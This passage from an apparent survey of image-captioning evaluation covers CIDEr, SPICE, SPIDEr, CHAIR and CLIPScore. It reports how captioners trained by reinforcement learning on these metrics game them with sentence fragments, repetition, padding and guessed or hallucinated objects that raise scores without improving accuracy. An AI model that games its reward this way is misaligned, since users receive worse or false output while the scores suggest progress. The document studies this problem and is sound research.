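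Despite CIDEr-D's defences, most of the gain in score in early runs came from fragments such as "with a" and "and a". Rennie and colleagues solved this by counting the end-of-sentence marker as a word. A caption that stops after "with a" then contains a sequence not found in complete references, so its reward drops substantially.

### Training on SPICE, and the SPIDEr compromise

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, trained one captioning model on several rewards, using a method that estimates the value of each word by completing the sentence several times from that point and averaging the scores. Training on BLEU-4 raised the model's BLEU-4 score on the COCO server from 29.4 to 34.6 but lowered its METEOR score from 25.1 to 24.9. Training on a weighted mix of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE gave a CIDEr-D score of 101.3,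 higher than every entry then on the leaderboard.

SPICE correlated best with human ratings of the COCO systems, so it seemed the natural reward. Training on it produced long, repetitive captions. One begins "a red double decker bus on a city street on a street" and then adds "with a bus on the street" twice. SPICE treats a caption as a set of tuples, so repetition does not lower the score.

The formula also rewards guessing. SPICE equals twice the number of matches divided by the total number of tuples in the caption and references, so adding a tuple raises the expected score whenever its chance of matching is more than half the current score. At a SPICE score of 0.2, roughly what COCO captioners achieve, mentioning anything with a better than one in ten chance of appearing in the references raises the expected score.

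Liu and colleagues distinguished two requirements that correlation studies had not separated: a good metric should give high scores to captions that people like, and people should like the captions that get high scores. SPICE met the first but not the second. Validation studies had tested it on captions from systems that were not trained to raise it, and those systems rarely produced captions that score high on SPICE but that people dislike.

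Their solution was SPIDEr, an equally weighted combination of SPICE and CIDEr. To test it, they collected captions for 492 random COCO test images. Three experienced raters saw each caption with its image and rated it "bad", "okay", "good" or "excellent", and the majority decided. A "bad" caption missed the main content or contained obvious hallucinations. They measured the share of captions that were at least "okay".

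The conventionally trained version reached 38%, while captions written by people reached 87%. Both reinforcement-trained versions beat the conventional one, and the version trained on SPIDEr beat the one trained on the four-metric mix by 4 percentage points, or about 20 images (p = 0.014). Yet the version trained on the mix had scored higher on every metric that the COCO server reported, so a developer who followed the leaderboard would have picked the worse captioner.

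Liu and colleagues attribute SPIDEr's advantage to its combination of SPICE, which checks content, and CIDEr, which checks phrasing. This is plausible because each part penalises captions that exploit the other. Repeating "on the street" does not lower a caption's SPICE score but does lower its CIDEr-D score, while a bland sentence that shares common phrases with the references gains little from SPICE. But the published significance tests do not compare SPIDEr with CIDEr alone, so they do not isolate the effect of adding SPICE. The rating scale also puts hallucinations and omissions in the same category, so the results cannot show whether SPIDEr reduced hallucinations.

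### A learned critic that ignored the image

In *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning*, Cui and colleagues argued that fixed formulas are hard to repair once someone finds a weakness. They trained a neural network critic to tell human captions from machine captions, and scored each caption by the critic's estimated probability that a person wrote it. The critic received the image and, optionally, a reference caption.

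They also made human captions defective in three ways, by pairing them with a different image, shuffling their words, or replacing words at random ("a hat sitting on a window sil looking out take the frisbie"). The table gives each metric's average score as the defects become more severe, relative to a score of 1 for the correct human caption (lower is better).

| Metric | Caption of another image | Shuffled words | Random words |
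|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| METEOR | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| CIDEr-D | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| SPICE | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Critic, not trained on defective captions | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Critic, trained on defective captions | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.47 |

Without defective captions in its training data, the critic could not detect any of the defects, although it was very good at its training task of distinguishing human captions from machine captions. It had full access to the image but used a text-only shortcut. Human captions contain many more rare words than machine captions, so the critic could tell them apart from vocabulary alone. It even classified random words as human writing.

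Training the critic on defective captions helped it detect all three kinds. It beat every other metric on captions with shuffled or random words, which a reader can spot without the picture. But it still did worse than CIDEr-D, SPICE and BLEU-4 on captions of another image. The picture mattered most here because these captions are fluent. The critic gave them 42% of the score of a correct caption, while CIDEr-D, which uses reference captions but not the image, gave them 11%. A simpler critic that could not combine image and caption in complex ways gave them nearly full marks, even after training on examples of them.

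Correlation with human ratings would not have revealed any of this. The critic trained without defective captions had a system-level correlation of 0.82 with overall human judgments across 12 COCO challenge entries and the human captions, compared with 0.76 for SPICE. Training with defective captions raised the critic's correlation to 0.94. On single captions from Flickr 8K, its Kendall correlation was 0.47, and SPICE's was 0.46. Cui and colleagues did not train a captioner against their critic, and they acknowledged that gaming was a concern for it too.

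### Repetition returns with long references

Training on CIDEr-D worked tolerably on COCO, which has five references per image, averaging 10.5 words each. In *CIDEr-R*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2021) tried it on #PraCegoVer, a collection of Portuguese image descriptions from Instagram with one reference per image, averaging 37.8 words. The trained model repeated itself. One of its captions describes a picture as a "foto aérea aérea aérea" ("aerial aerial aerial photo") and then mentions houses six times.

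The cause was the length penalty, which depends on how many words the caption and reference differ by, regardless of the reference's length. With a 40-word reference, a 20-word caption keeps only 0.4% of its score, even if it is accurate. If the model pads it to 34 words, it keeps 61%, over 150 times as much. Another of CIDEr-D's defences, the limit on credit for repeated words, was meant to prevent such padding. It ensures that the padding earns nothing by itself, but the model still gains far more from the smaller length penalty than it would by leaving the caption short.

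CIDEr-R makes the length penalty proportional to the reference's length and adds a separate penalty for repeated words. The 20-word caption keeps about 95% of its score before any deduction for repetition. Models trained on CIDEr-R wrote shorter, less repetitive captions.

The evidence that these captions are better overall is weaker. Training on CIDEr-R gave a higher SPICE score than training on CIDEr-D on COCO images with a single, often long reference (23.5 against 22.7), but a lower score with the full set of five references (20.3 against 21.1). When only one reference was available, CIDEr-R matched human choices between existing machine captions 1.2 percentage points more often than CIDEr-D. Dos Santos and colleagues used metric scores and examples, rather than human ratings, to assess the captions produced by CIDEr-R training.

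### Errors that only the picture reveals

Anyone who reads the captions will notice sentence fragments, repeated phrases and padding, even without seeing the image. Researchers therefore found these faults quickly, and could fix each with a rule about wording.

Other captions in the same papers read well but misdescribe the image. One of Liu and colleagues' test images shows a red fire truck. The model trained on the four-metric mix wrote "a red bus driving down a city street", while the one trained on SPIDEr correctly mentioned a fire truck. In dos Santos and colleagues' examples, the model trained on CIDEr-D described two kayaks on a river bank as "a yellow and yellow boat". The CIDEr-R model avoided the repetition but called the boat a surfboard. For a photograph of three named women in a bookshop, it described someone called Bárbara sitting in a library.

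Training can also make a model more confident in a false caption. Rennie and colleagues show a picture of a boat in an unusual place, next to a building. Before reinforcement learning, their simplest models described it as "a couple of bikes parked next to each other", and afterwards as "a statue of a man on a bike with a building". Both captions are wrong, but the average probability the models gave each word rose from 37% to 69%. The same training helped a stronger group of models, which first described the picture with an incoherent sentence about a blue umbrella and afterwards with a correct one about a blue boat.

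These are selected examples, so they cannot show whether training on metrics made false content more or less common. That requires comparing many captions with their images. A 2018 study did this and found that CIDEr training often increased hallucination. None of the repaired formulas addressed the problem, because they changed only how the metrics compare texts.

### CIDEr as a reward in 2025 and 2026

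Some researchers still train captioners on CIDEr, mostly with small or specialised models. Liang (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning*, kept the reward but replaced the training algorithm with one developed for language models. It samples five captions per image, compares each with the group's average and penalises drift from the original model. On COCO, self-critical training raised CIDEr from 84.3 to 97.6 but left SPICE at 16.4, while the new algorithm raised CIDEr to 100.0 and SPICE to 17.1. *Dual-Stream Collaborative Transformer for Image Captioning* (2026) still follows the older method and reports separate results for "CIDEr Score Optimization", which raised its CIDEr score from 123.6 to 137.6.

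Remote sensing systems that describe what changed between two aerial or satellite images are also now trained on the metrics. *HIMEC* (2026) uses self-critical training as a second stage. *MGRL-RSCC* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines BLEU and CIDEr with other rewards, one of which checks whether the caption and the references agree that something changed. A caption gets 1 point for agreeing, loses half a point for inventing a change and loses a full point for missing one, so training discourages omissions more than hallucinations.

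*A Semantics-First Approach to Multimodal Video Captioning with Frozen Encoders* (Chiwara and Guven, 2026) applied CIDEr training to a video captioner built on a 2.7-billion-parameter language model. Its CIDEr score rose from 0.79 to 62.0. Chiwara and Guven attribute the low starting score to the model's wordiness, so it does not show that nearly all the captions were wrong, and much of the gain probably came from learning to write as briefly as the annotators. Without measures to stabilise training, the model collapsed and CIDEr fell to 0.11.

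Developers of general VLMs, which write much longer descriptions, have largely turned to other rewards. *CCCaption* (2026) rewards captions for covering the facts in an image and for stating only facts that the image supports. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) has a judge model score captions against a checklist, and *Re³Cap* (2026) tests several rewards, including one based on CLIP. *VCap* still uses a reference caption, but does not assume that the reference is good enough to imitate. CIDEr still appears in *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), where one of the baselines trains on the sum of a judge's score, a CLIP score and CIDEr, with substitutes for human references.

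## 2018 to 2022: object hallucination and what the standard scores missed

COCO images come with labels for 80 kinds of object, such as people, dogs and dining tables, which made it possible to check whether CIDEr training makes captions less truthful. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) used these labels to count the objects that captions mentioned but the images didn't contain.

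### Counting invented objects

Their metric, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), starts by finding the words in a caption that name one of the 80 kinds of object. A list of synonyms maps "player" to "person", for example, and a special rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if it is among the image's labels or if a reference caption mentions it, and otherwise as hallucinated. There are two versions, one per object and one per caption (or sentence):

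CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

CHAIR needs both the labels and the reference captions because each has gaps. People call coffee tables and side tables "table", but COCO labels only dining tables, so with the labels alone, CHAIR would count many correct mentions as hallucinations. With the captions alone, it would make the same mistake for objects that the caption writers didn't mention.

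The paper's first example is a picture of a woman on the phone. One system wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there is no bench. One of the caption's three objects (person, phone and bench) is invented, so CHAIRi is 1/3 and CHAIRs is 1. A second system wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone" and scored 0 on both. For the two captions together, CHAIRi would be 1/5 and CHAIRs would be 1/2.

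The caption with the bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, and the correct one scored 0.54. The false caption also scored higher on SPICE, by 0.22 to 0.13, but slightly lower on METEOR, by 0.23 to 0.26. The false caption is longer and probably matches more of the description of the woman in the references, which outweighs the penalty for one wrong noun.

### Hallucination after CIDEr training

Rohrbach and colleagues ran CHAIR on captions for 5,000 COCO test images. They compared five systems before and after self-critical training on CIDEr. Only the last three systems can attend to particular parts of the image. One of them, TopDown-BB, attends to regions that an object detector has picked out.

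| System | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | CHAIRs before (%) | CHAIRs after (%) | CHAIRi before (%) | CHAIRi after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7 | 17.7 | 12.6 | 12.9 |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4 | 14.4 | 11.0 | 10.1 |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8 | 12.2 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 8.8 |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3 | 10.4 | 5.9 | 6.9 |

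CIDEr rose for all five. The share of captions with an invented object rose for three, stayed the same for one and fell for one, FC. TopDown changed most, from about 420 such captions to 680. Its SPICE and METEOR scores also rose slightly, so none of the three standard scores reflected the increase in invented objects. That increase is far too large to be due to the choice of test images, but the drop for FC is small enough that it could be.

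Before systems were trained on CIDEr, it was a fairly good guide to which ones hallucinated less. Across the paper's seven conventionally trained systems, the correlation between CIDEr and CHAIRs in the published figures is −0.90. Adding the five CIDEr-trained versions weakens it to −0.61. A developer who had checked only the first seven systems would have had good reason to trust CIDEr, but training TopDown on it would have made the model hallucinate more.

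Some of the increases depend on how the system picks its words. The figures in the table come from beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial captions at each step. When the CIDEr-trained Att2In kept only one, its CHAIRs was 10.8%, the same as for the conventionally trained version with five. The conventionally trained version did worse with smaller beams, so without beam search, CIDEr training would not raise Att2In's CHAIRs.

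It did not disappear for TopDown-BB. In *Let there be a clock on the beach*, Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021) retrained that design and tested it without beam search. CIDEr rose from 108.4 to 121.5 and CHAIRs from 10.1% to 11.9%. For AoA, a newer system, CIDEr rose from 111.0 to 127.2 and CHAIRs only from 9.1% to 9.6%.

The same paper shows that CIDEr can rise without an increase in hallucination. Biten and colleagues gave both systems an additional input, a list of objects that a detector had found in the image. With this list, CIDEr training raised TopDown-BB's CIDEr from 112.7 to 124.7 while CHAIRs fell from 6.4% to 5.9%. For AoA, however, CHAIRs still rose, from 7.1% to 7.8%. TopDown-BB may have improved partly because naming the right objects also earns CIDEr points. A system that recognises what is in the picture can raise its score by mentioning it, without having to guess what the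 references are likely to contain.

Rohrbach and colleagues found the opposite effect in a system trained to write captions that a second network could not distinguish from human ones. Its CIDEr was 79.3, compared with 100.4 for a conventionally trained baseline, so the method would have looked like a failure by CIDEr alone. But CHAIRs improved from 10.7% to 8.2%, and people in an earlier evaluation had found the two systems' captions about equally good.

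### How closely the standard scores follow CHAIR

Rohrbach and colleagues next tested whether the standard scores could identify individual captions that contain an invented object. For three systems, they correlated each caption's score with a value that was 1 if CHAIR detected no hallucination and 0 if it detected one.

| Metric | FC | Att2In | TopDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 0.318 | 0.284 | 0.215 |
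| CIDEr | 0.258 | 0.228 | 0.185 |
| METEOR | 0.240 | 0.210 | 0.168 |

All nine correlations are positive, so captions without invented objects tend to score higher. The correlations are weak, although not quite as weak as they look. When one variable can only be 0 or 1 and one of those values is rare, even a perfect metric cannot reach a correlation of 1. If 10% of captions contain an invented object and the scores follow a bell curve, a metric that ranked all of these captions below all the others would have a correlation of just under 0.6. This limit falls as hallucinations become rarer, which may partly explain why the correlations are lowest for TopDown.

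The labels in this test came from CHAIR rather than from people, and CHAIR uses the same reference captions as the standard metrics. If a caption correctly mentioned a coffee table that no reference mentions, CHAIR would count it as a hallucination, and CIDEr would probably lower the caption's score for the unmatched word. The two metrics would then agree even though both were wrong. The correlations therefore show how closely the standard scores follow one automatic check for 80 kinds of object, not how closely they match people's judgments of hallucination.

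A modified version of TopDown helps show why the scores miss these errors. Rohrbach and colleagues changed it so that it could name one of the 80 kinds of object only if that object was in the image. For a picture of a bed, the original system wrote "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room" and the restricted one wrote "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it". There was no cat, but CIDEr gave the first caption 69.7 and the second 52.5. SPICE ranked them correctly, giving the first 12.1 and the second 23.5.

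In another picture, an animal lies on the ground near a frisbee. The original system's caption wrongly called the animal a cat but mentioned the frisbee. The restricted system produced "A black and white animal laying on the ground" and left the frisbee out. CIDEr scored the caption with the cat higher, at 37.0 to 17.4. The higher score is partly justified, because that caption correctly mentions the frisbee. But a single score cannot show whether the caption gained more from the frisbee than it lost from the cat.

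The same SPICE score can also mean a different risk of hallucination for different systems. Among captions scoring between 10 and 20, fewer of TopDown's than FC's contained an invented object. Researchers therefore could not use a fixed SPICE score as a threshold for trustworthy captions.

### What people preferred

Rohrbach and colleagues also ran a human study on 500 test images, each captioned by five systems, including TopDown before and after CIDEr training. Three online workers looked at each image and rated its captions by preference, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). For each image, the researchers correlated the five captions' average ratings with their metric scores, then averaged the correlations over all images. They repeated the calculation after adding 1 − CHAIRs or 1 − CHAIRi to each metric's score.

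| Metric | Alone | With 1 − CHAIRs | With 1 − CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 0.282 | 0.321 | 0.322 |
| METEOR | 0.269 | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| SPICE | 0.248 | 0.277 | 0.281 |

The gains are consistent but small. One reason is that CHAIR can only help when some of the five captions contain a hallucination and others do not. If none of them does, the addition raises every score by 1 and the correlation stays the same. If the five systems' errors were independent, their overall hallucination rates imply that this would happen for about 60% of images. CIDEr's average gain of 0.039 would then come from the other 40%, where the gain would average about 0.1.

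The study shows that CHAIR contains information about people's preferences that the standard scores lack. It does not show that CHAIR identifies the captions people would call hallucinated, because nobody asked the raters whether a caption mentioned anything that was not in the picture. A rater may have given a 2 to a caption with an invented bench because of the bench or because the caption was dull. Of the three metrics, SPICE followed CHAIR's labels most closely but human preferences least closely, so agreement with CHAIR and agreement with human preferences do not measure the same thing.

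Rohrbach and colleagues released the ratings with their code, but the paper gives only the correlations. It does not show whether people liked TopDown's captions less after CIDEr training, which would have been the most direct test of whether the extra hallucinations mattered to them. Earlier research cited in the paper gives some reason to think the hallucinations would matter. Judges in a video description challenge cared more about correctness than about specific detail, and many visually impaired people in another study preferred correct captions to complete ones.

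Three years later, *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) separated the two qualities. Four of the authors rated captions for 500 COCO images from 1 to 5 on precision (how accurate the caption is) and recall (how well it covers what matters). Precision covered invented objects as well as wrong colours, counts and relations. The four captioning systems had average precision ratings between 4.29 and 4.54, and CIDEr ranked them in the same order. Captions written by people were the most precise, at 4.82, but CIDEr placed them fourth of five, with 111.5 against 141.8 for the best system. The published averages give a correlation of 0.94 between CIDEr and precision for the four systems alone, which falls to −0.13 when the human captions are added. As in the 2015 COCO challenge, CIDEr ranked the systems sensibly but scored the human captions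 too low.

No one compared CHAIR with expert labels of hallucination until Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested it on 400 captions in *ALOHa*. It scored 36.85, barely above the 33.75 of a baseline that gives every caption the same label. The expert labels also covered wrong verbs and relations, which CHAIR was not designed to detect.

### Guessing from the wording

Invented objects are rarely random. In Rohrbach and colleagues' data, furniture accounted for 20 to 50% of them, depending on the system, and the dining table was the most common in nearly all systems. It often followed "sitting" or "top", as in "sitting on top of a table". "Kitchen" often came before an invented sink, and "laying" before an invented bed. Invented objects appeared late, on average at the sixth word of captions that averaged nine words, when the system already had much of a sentence to continue.

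This pattern suggests a language prior, a tendency to choose words because they usually go together, whatever the image shows. The other obvious explanation is that the system misrecognised something in the picture. To separate the two, the researchers trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. They then measured how well each model's predictions matched the objects in the captions:

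image consistency = probability of the object according to the image model

language consistency = 1 / the object's rank among the language model's predictions

Both consistency scores are averages over the objects in a caption. In the paper's example, a system described a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. The image model's top predictions were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The language model's first choice for the last word was "fork", which gives a language consistency of 1. If the system had written "bowl", the language model's third choice, the language consistency would have been 1/3.

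The researchers applied both measures to five versions of TopDown, from the full system to one with most of its visual components removed. The full system invented an object in 10.8% of captions. Removing attention raised the rate to 14.2%, and also removing information about where things are in the image raised it to 25.7%. The more a version hallucinated, the more its errors resembled the language model's predictions rather than the image model's. As FC trained, its errors went from resembling the language model's to resembling the image model's, which suggests that it learned to write fluent sentences before it learned to use the picture.

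The two kinds of error are equally false but differ in visual grounding. A system that mistakes a dog for a cat has used the image badly, while one that adds a fork because the sentence mentions a plate may not have used it at all. But the consistency measures cannot fully separate these cases, because forks tend to lie next to plates, and an image model can also learn to predict a fork when the image shows a plate. The results also come from a handful of related systems and show a pattern across them, not the cause of any particular error.

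Rohrbach and colleagues also split COCO so that no pair of objects in the test captions had appeared together in the training captions. CHAIRs rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for TopDown and from 15.4% to 21.3% for FC, as one would expect if the systems relied on familiar pairs.

Biten and colleagues tried to break the habit by changing the training captions. They replaced objects at random, so that a person playing with a dog might become a fork playing with a dog, and changed the list of object names to match. For one picture of a man on a beach, the ordinary systems wrongly mentioned a surfboard or a frisbee, while a system trained this way correctly mentioned a clock. The list of objects had already lowered CHAIRs, and the best version of the method lowered it only a little further, from 6.4% to 5.9% for TopDown-BB and from 7.1% to 6.2% for AoA.

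They also removed each input in turn, a variant of the image-removal test. When TopDown-BB had only the list of objects, without visual features, it invented an object in 35.8% of captions. After training with replaced objects, the figure was 20.2%. The new system hallucinated less partly because it relied more on the list and less on the visual features. This was an improvement because the list also comes from the image, but it makes the detector's mistakes more likely to end up in the caption.

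### Fewer errors by saying less

A captioning model can avoid hallucinations by leaving out uncertain details, but this tends to lower its CIDEr score. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, trained five copies of each system and penalized words on which the copies disagreed. In a TopDown-BB system, the strongest penalty reduced the share of mentioned objects that were invented from 5.5% to 3.6%, but it also reduced the CIDEr score. The captions mentioned 6,493 objects instead of 7,328, which works out to about 170 fewer invented objects and 670 fewer correct ones.

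Whether that is a good trade depends on the reader. For someone who cannot see the picture, one invented object may be worse than four omissions, a preference that CIDEr scores cannot reflect.

CHAIR has the opposite bias, since it never penalises omissions. When Xiao and Wang heavily penalised a different kind of uncertainty, 28.4% of the captions became generic statements such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for". These mention no objects, so CHAIR does not penalise them. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had the same problem when they used CHAIR as a training reward in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*. CHAIRi fell from 27.1% to 6.3%, but the share of the image's objects that the captions mentioned fell from 71.3% to 20.6%. A reward that also counted missing objects kept this share at 70.2% and still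 reduced CHAIRi to 6.8%.

Xiao and Wang also checked verbs, which CHAIR ignores. They judged by hand whether about 400 verbs per system suited the image. Of the verbs the systems were least certain about, 22% to 44% were wrong. So CHAIR counts only some of the errors a person would call hallucination, even in captions of nine or ten words.

### The same conflict in pretrained models

The systems in the 2018 study had learned captioning almost entirely from COCO. By 2022, most leading captioners had first trained on millions of images and texts. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested whether this had resolved the conflict. They compared models on COCO and NoCaps before and after CIDEr training. NoCaps includes many kinds of object that COCO does not cover, so they extended CHAIR to 139 kinds of object for it and used the images least like those in COCO.

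| Model and test images | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | CHAIRs before (%) | CHAIRs after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR Base, COCO | 117.6 | 134.2 | 13.0 | 13.5 |
| VinVL Base, COCO | 129.3 | 140.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| VinVL Large, COCO | 130.8 | 140.9 | 10.5 | 10.6 |
| OFA Large, COCO | 140.5 | 149.5 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| VinVL Base, NoCaps | 83.1 | 87.5 | 21.2 | 32.1 |
| OFA Large, NoCaps | 103.2 | 113.1 | 10.2 | 12.4 |

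On COCO, CIDEr training no longer increased hallucination much. Three models hallucinated slightly more after it, by at most 0.9 percentage points, and OFA hallucinated less. On NoCaps, both models tested hallucinated more. The share of VinVL Base's captions with an invented object rose from about one in five to nearly one in three, while its CIDEr score improved. In one example, the model correctly described a waste container "with a face painted on it", but after CIDEr training it described the container "with a picture of a dog on it".

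Dai and colleagues suggest that CIDEr training leads models to add riskier details, which are more often wrong when the objects are unfamiliar. This would fit the earlier finding that TopDown-BB improved once it had a list of the objects in the image. It also means that testing only on COCO, where developers usually measured progress, would have made the side effect look negligible. A weaker effect in the same direction has since appeared with other rewards. *CCCaption* reports that CapRL 3B, a captioner trained by reinforcement learning without a reward for correctness, scored 1.27% lower on a hallucination test than the model it started from.

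In further experiments, Dai and colleagues combined CLIP's image encoder with a language model and gave versions of this model different additional pretraining before training them to write COCO captions. They trained one version to tell matching image–caption pairs from non-matching ones, as CLIP was trained. They trained two others to write captions, one on short descriptions of parts of an image ("The water is calm") from the Visual Genome dataset and the other on a much larger set of captions from the web.

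| Additional pretraining | CIDEr, COCO | CHAIRs, COCO (%) | CIDEr, NoCaps | CHAIRs, NoCaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120.7 | 11.6 | 59.8 | 33.5 |
| Matching images with captions | 120.5 | 11.7 | 59.9 | 33.8 |
| Writing Visual Genome captions | 120.3 | 9.8 | 62.8 | 13.9 |
| Writing web captions | 122.3 | 10.9 | 92.1 | 14.5 |

Visual Genome captions cut hallucination on NoCaps by more than half, but CIDEr rose by only 3 points there and fell slightly on COCO. Web captions cut hallucination on NoCaps by a similar amount and raised CIDEr by 32 points. A researcher looking only at CIDEr would have concluded that the Visual Genome captions hardly helped. Part of their benefit came from the model mentioning fewer objects, but the drop on NoCaps was 0.24 objects per caption, too small to explain all of the reduction in hallucination.

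Training models to match whole images with whole captions made almost no difference to hallucination. Dai and colleagues think this is because the training teaches a model whether a caption fits an image overall, but not which word belongs to which part of the image. A variant that compared individual words with small image patches did slightly better, with CHAIR scores of 11.3% on COCO and 32.9% on NoCaps.

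## 2021 to 2025: replacing reference captions with image-text models

CLIP was already the basis of a new family of caption metrics when Dai and colleagues ran their experiment. It learned by matching whole images with whole captions, and in that experiment this kind of training did little to stop their captioner from inventing objects.

### Scoring captions with CLIP

Hessel and colleagues pointed out that people judge a caption by looking at the picture rather than by comparing it with other captions. A metric that did the same would need no references and could credit correct details that no reference mentions. It also seemed to solve the problem of hallucination, since it would check whether there was a bench using the picture itself rather than a few people's descriptions of it.

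CLIPScore is a rescaled cosine between CLIP's representations of the image, v, and the caption, c. CLIP learned these representations from large batches of images and their captions. For each image, training minimises

loss = −log [e^(cos(v, c) / τ) / Σ e^(cos(v, c′) / τ)]

where c is the image's own caption, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and τ controls how much small differences count. A second term does the same in the other direction, picking the right image for each caption. If the right caption has a cosine of 0.30, two others have 0.10 and 0.05, and τ is 0.1, the model gives the right one a probability of 82%. The wrong captions belong to other images, so most are easy to rule out. CLIP seldom has to notice that a single detail in an otherwise correct caption is false.

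Where references exist, RefCLIPScore combines both sources:

RefCLIPScore = 2 × a × b / (a + b)

Here a is the CLIPScore and b is the caption's highest cosine with any reference.

CLIPScore agreed with human ratings of single captions better than the older metrics did, although it used no references and they used four or five. Its Kendall correlation with the expert ratings for Flickr 8K was 0.51, compared with 0.45 for SPICE and 0.44 for CIDEr. On Composite, the correlations were 0.54, 0.40 and 0.38. RefCLIPScore did slightly better, with 0.53 on Flickr 8K and 0.55 on Composite.

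CLIP might have memorised popular test images, so Hessel and colleagues also tested CLIPScore on 250 of their own photographs that had never been online. CLIPScore picked the caption preferred by most of three raters in 86% of cases, while always picking the shorter caption would have been right in 72%. In a separate test on clip art, they replaced the correct images with random ones, a variant of the image-removal test. Accuracy was much higher with the correct images than with the random ones, where it was 53%, close to chance. CLIPScore therefore uses the picture, which n-gram metrics cannot do.

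CLIPScore worked less well when a good caption included information that the picture could not show. For images from New York Times articles, METEOR matched human choices between two captions 93% of the time and CLIPScore 65%. For a photograph of a room in a Manhattan home, CLIPScore was higher for "The dining room at Elle Decor", but people chose a caption that mentioned the Junior League of New York, which had organised a tour of the home.

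### One wrong word

To test sensitivity to hallucination, Hessel and colleagues used FOIL, a 2017 dataset of COCO captions in which one noun has been swapped for a plausible wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". A metric is right if it scores the original caption above the altered one. The table gives accuracy on 32,000 pairs, where guessing would score 50%. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the words of a caption with those of its references, and does not use the image.

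| Metric | No references (%) | One reference (%) | Four references (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | – | 66.5 | 82.6 |
| SPICE | – | 75.5 | 86.1 |
| CIDEr | – | 82.5 | 90.6 |
| BERTScore | – | 88.6 | 92.1 |
| CLIPScore | 87.2 | – | – |
| RefCLIPScore | – | 91.0 | 92.6 |

On FOIL, which tests whether a metric can detect a wrong noun swapped into a caption, CLIPScore beat CIDEr when CIDEr had one reference caption but not when it had four. BERTScore beat CLIPScore with a single reference. When several people describe a picture of a motorcycle, most will write "motorcycle", so a metric can detect the swap by comparing the caption with the references, without using the picture. FOIL is therefore a weak test of how much a metric gains from using the image when many references are available.

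The FOIL pairs are also easier to judge than the captions a metric normally compares. The two captions in a pair differ in only one word, so even a slight penalty for the wrong noun decides the comparison. Captions from different systems also differ in length, wording and the things they mention, and any of these differences can outweigh one false noun. This helps explain why CIDEr scored 90.6% on FOIL even though its scores were only weakly related to invented objects in Rohrbach and colleagues' study.

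### Coverage more than accuracy

Kasai and colleagues collected separate ratings of captions' precision (accuracy) and recall (coverage) under their THumB protocol, and used them to measure which of the two a metric correlates with more closely. The table gives Pearson correlations over single captions, including those written by people. The last row shows RefCLIPScore without the image, so it compares captions only with the references.

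| Metric | Precision | Recall | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| CIDEr | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| CLIPScore | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| RefCLIPScore | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| RefCLIPScore without the image | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.34 |

CLIPScore's advantage over CIDEr in the overall rating comes entirely from recall. On precision it scored 0.04 lower than CIDEr, a gap too small to show that it did worse. More surprisingly, adding the image raised the correlation with recall from 0.11 to 0.26 but lowered the correlation with precision from 0.37 to 0.31 (last two rows).

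Scoring captions against the image fixed one of CIDEr's faults, since CLIPScore ranked the human captions first, at 0.791 against 0.784 for the best captioning system. The best and worst systems differed by 0.037 in overall human rating for every 0.004 in CLIPScore. The human captions were rated 0.31 above the best system, but their CLIPScore was only 0.007 higher.

A metric that follows recall is poorly suited to catching invented content. It scores a caption higher for mentioning the rainbow over a fire hydrant, which CIDEr often fails to do. But it may also score a longer caption that mentions the rainbow and invents a dog above a short caption that is entirely true.

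The THumB and FOIL results can both be right. FOIL replaces a correct noun with a wrong one, so the altered caption lacks something true as well as containing something false. A metric that only rewarded correct mentions would therefore pass FOIL. Captioning systems often add an object to a sentence that was already complete, like the fork beside the broccoli, and FOIL has no examples of that.

### Negation, word order and small errors

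Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, tested three reference-free metrics, CLIPScore, PAC-S and UMIC, on errors that a model had actually made. PAC-S is a version of CLIP trained further on cleaner captions and on synthetic images and captions. UMIC uses a different image-text model, trained to tell reference captions from deliberately damaged ones. Ahmadi and Agrawal collected a model's wrong answers to questions about photographs, then used a language model to turn each question into two sentences, one with the correct answer and one with the wrong answer. A typical sentence is "The color of the grass is brown."

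The table shows how often each metric failed to score the correct sentence above the wrong one. The researchers made the wrong sentences by reversing the answers to yes/no questions for negation and shuffling correct sentences for word order.

| Wrong version | CLIPScore (%) | PAC-S (%) | UMIC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's wrong answer | 46.3 | 46.8 | 46.0 |
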